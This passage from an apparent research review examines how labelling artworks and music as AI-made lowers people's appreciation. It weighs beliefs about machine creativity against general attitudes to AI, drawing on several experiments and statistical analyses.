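Adjusting for attitude and other traits only reduced the label effect from 0.28 to 0.21 points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43). Stammer and colleagues also argue that attitudes largely explain the effect, because it was no longer significant after this adjustment. But random assignment should make the groups similar in attitude, so attitude could explain a difference only if the groups happened to be unbalanced. Listeners also answered the ATTARI-12 last. If hearing mediocre "AI music" lowered their opinion of AI, adjusting for that opinion would remove part of the label's effect.

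Genre did not change the label effect in this study. Shank and colleagues found a penalty for classical music, but the 15 styles here did not include it, so the results may not conflict. The analysis also treated ratings of the same song in different groups as unrelated, which makes differences between genres harder to detect. The choice of AI system mattered more than any label. Listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels.

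### The belief that creativity is uniquely human

In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 people on art such as paintings and music. People liked the same work less when it was labelled as made by AI. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the label reduced how creative people found the work and how much awe they felt, especially if they believed that creativity is uniquely human. In the moderation equation, this belief replaces attitude and b3 is negative, so the label's negative effect grows as the belief gets stronger.

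This is better evidence than the correlation in the experiment by Hong, Peng and Williams, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings would affect both labels. But the result is partly almost a matter of logic, since someone who thinks only humans can be creative has to rate an AI's painting as uncreative to be consistent. The finding about awe is more informative, because a person could be awed by a painting, as by a sunset, without thinking its source is creative.

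Millet and colleagues explain the penalty as a way for people to defend their view of humanity's place in the world. They argue that AI art threatens this view because people regard artistic creativity as one of the last exclusively human abilities. Dolese's explanation in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) depends less on threat. It suggests that people value a work partly as the trace of a human act involving intention, effort and insight. When they cannot connect a picture to such an act, it loses some of its meaning, however good it looks. Dolese also expects this loss to cause anger and unease, but offers no new data.

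The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people penalize AI-labelled art because they feel threatened, those who feel that AI endangers human identity should judge it most harshly. A study of 470 Americans provides a rough test of this.

### Accepting AI as an artist

For *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to three groups. One group saw a picture credited to a human artist called Mika J. Baker, another saw a picture credited to AI, and a control group saw no picture. Midjourney generated all the pictures, which were the same under both labels. The two groups that saw a picture rated how beautiful, meaningful and moving it was on a seven-point scale. Everyone then answered questions about careers in art, whether AI should count as an artist, whether AI is a threat, and whether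 it has a mind.

Appreciation averaged 4.93 with the human label and 4.32 with the AI label (d = 0.47). The table shows how appreciation correlated with people's views of AI.

| View of AI | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| AI should count as an artist | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| AI threatens jobs and wellbeing | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| AI threatens human identity | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| AI can have feelings | 0.18 | 0.06 |
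| AI can plan and control itself | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The first row is the most important. Accepting AI as an artist was clearly related to appreciation of pictures labelled as AI-made but almost unrelated to appreciation of those labelled as human-made, and the difference between the two correlations is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). People one standard deviation below the average in acceptance rated AI-labelled pictures about 1.2 points lower than human-labelled ones, while people one standard deviation above it showed almost no penalty.

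The third row is evidence against the idea that people are defending themselves against a threat. The correlation between feeling that AI threatens human identity and appreciating AI-labelled art was weak and not significant. But people may defend themselves against a threat without reporting it in a questionnaire, and Dunham and colleagues found changes in nervous system activity that they interpreted as a response to threat.

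The low correlations in the last two rows help interpret Jang's result. People who attributed feelings to AI were more likely to accept it as an artist (a correlation of 0.38), but the published correlations imply that, among people with the same level of acceptance, attributing feelings to AI does not help predict appreciation. Ratings are associated with acceptance of AI as an artist, which beliefs about AI's mind may influence.

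### Does the belief shape the rating, or the rating the belief?

Malecki and colleagues asked people about AI after they had rated the picture, to find out whether seeing AI art changes opinions of AI, and on average it did not. Acceptance of AI as an artist was 2.66 in the AI-label group, which was not significantly different from 2.49 in the human-label group or 2.36 in the control group. The researchers suggest that exposure changes opinions only when people appreciate the art. If so, the correlation of 0.49 arises at least partly because people's ratings of the picture influenced their beliefs about AI.

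An unchanged average does not rule this out, because some people may have become more accepting and others less so. But, as with the readers of AI-labelled stories, such changes should have made opinions in the AI-label group more varied. If one variable causes the share r² of the variation in another, then

spread with the influence = spread without it / √(1 − r²)

With r at 0.49, the spread should be about 15% larger. By the same reasoning, if people's existing beliefs influenced their ratings, appreciation should vary more under the AI label than under the human label. The table compares the standard deviations each explanation predicts with those Malecki and colleagues report, using the human-label group as the baseline.

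| | Human label | AI label: expected if belief shapes rating | AI label: expected if rating shapes belief | AI label: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of appreciation | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Spread of acceptance | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.58 |

The results are consistent with beliefs shaping ratings, but the evidence is indirect. Appreciation varied more under the AI label than under the human label, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02), but acceptance did not. Most people gave low acceptance ratings, so those who disliked the picture had little room to go lower, which would limit any increase in spread. Ratings under the human label were closer to the top of the scale, which may have reduced their spread.

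Researchers could get more convincing evidence by asking about the belief a week or more before showing the art, or by changing the belief experimentally. He and Sun describe a 2022 experiment in which Hong, Fischer and colleagues varied how they presented an AI composer to 124 people. Giving it humanlike attributes made people more willing to accept it as a musician, and those who accepted it appreciated its music more. The effect on acceptance is causal, because the researchers controlled the description. The link between acceptance and appreciation is still a correlation, since enjoying the music may have made listeners more willing to call the composer a musician.

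In daily life, beliefs about machine creativity could affect how people respond to AI art and music, and those responses could also change the beliefs. A person who doubts that machines can be creative may dismiss the first AI song they hear, then change their mind after enjoying several others. Experiments with one picture or a single session cannot detect this.

### Judging a work creative and liking it

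Beliefs about machine creativity should relate most closely to ratings of creativity, which can differ from liking. *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students* (Xiong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which Chinese students rated the creativity of three-line poems and oil paintings by humans and AI. When the researchers hid the source, students rated the AI poems as more creative than the human ones and the paintings as about equally creative. When students had to guess the source, they correctly identified it for 55% of the poems and 41% of the paintings, and they rated works they attributed to AI as less creative.

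In the third experiment, the researchers put human and AI labels on both human-made and AI-made works. The AI label lowered creativity ratings for both. The analysis adjusted for how much students liked each work, so the label seems to have affected their judgement of creativity beyond any effect on their enjoyment.

The penalty was smaller among students with more exposure to AI and among those studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether scores on a belief scale predicted the size of the penalty, so there are several possible explanations. These students may have been more willing to accept AI as creative, more favourable to AI in general, more knowledgeable about how the systems work, or less concerned about whether a poem had a human author.

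### Weighing the narrow belief against general attitude

No published study appears to have used both a general attitude score and a belief about machine creativity in one model to predict responses to creative work. Ansani and colleagues measured general attitudes and Dunham and colleagues measured beliefs about creativity, but in different people and with different music. Comparing correlations between studies is a poor substitute. Hong, Peng and Williams found a correlation of 0.49 for the belief, and Stammer and colleagues found 0.37 for the ATTARI-12, but with samples of 299 and 178, a difference of that size could be chance. The comparison also favors the general score, because Stammer and colleagues averaged each listener's ratings over 18 pieces, while listeners in the study by Hong, Peng and Williams heard only one.

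The results of Malecki and colleagues allow a closer comparison, since the same people reported a narrow belief and a broader worry about AI. From the published correlations, one can calculate how much of the variation in appreciation of AI-labelled art each predictor accounts for:

| Predictors in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| AI threatens jobs and wellbeing | 8% |
| AI should count as an artist | 24% |
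| Both | 26% |

Adding the narrow belief about machine creativity to worry about jobs and wellbeing raises the variance explained by 18 percentage points, while adding the worry to the belief raises it by only two. But this worry is only the unfavourable side of a general attitude toward AI. On the GAAIS, favourable scores were more closely related to comfort with AI applications than unfavourable scores were, so a complete attitude score might add more than two points.

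The principle of compatibility would explain why the narrow belief is the better predictor, since it concerns the same subject as the rating. The ATTARI-12 results also fit. When Stammer and colleagues entered the scale's three components together, only the behavioural items, which are about wanting to use or avoid AI technologies, still predicted liking. These items are closer to the choice of an AI product than beliefs about AI's effects on the world.

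The belief questions may predict the outcome simply because they restate it. This is a serious problem where the outcome is perceived creativity, as in much of the work by Millet and colleagues and by Hong, Peng and Williams. It is a smaller problem in the study by Malecki and colleagues, where people rated whether a picture was beautiful and whether it moved them, since a person can find a picture beautiful without regarding its maker as an artist. The correlation in that study was also 0.49, which suggests that repeated wording is not the main source of the link, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

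Someone can also fully accept that AI is creative and still reject AI art for other reasons. Several listeners in the study by Stammer and colleagues objected that AI companies had trained their systems on musicians' work without consent, or that AI would replace musicians. Dolese points out that people may see AI as a tool that humans use. Someone with this view would deny that AI is an artist but might still enjoy the pictures people make with it.

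To separate the two predictors, researchers would need to measure both well before showing the works, assign labels at random and fit a longer version of the moderation equation:

rating = b0 + b1(label) + b2(attitude) + b3(belief) + b4(label × attitude) + b5(label × belief)

Here b4 is how much general attitude changes the label effect among people with the same belief about creativity, and b5 is how much the belief changes it among people with the same general attitude. The test needs more people than a test of either predictor alone because the two are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, it takes about a third more people to estimate b4 or b5 as precisely.
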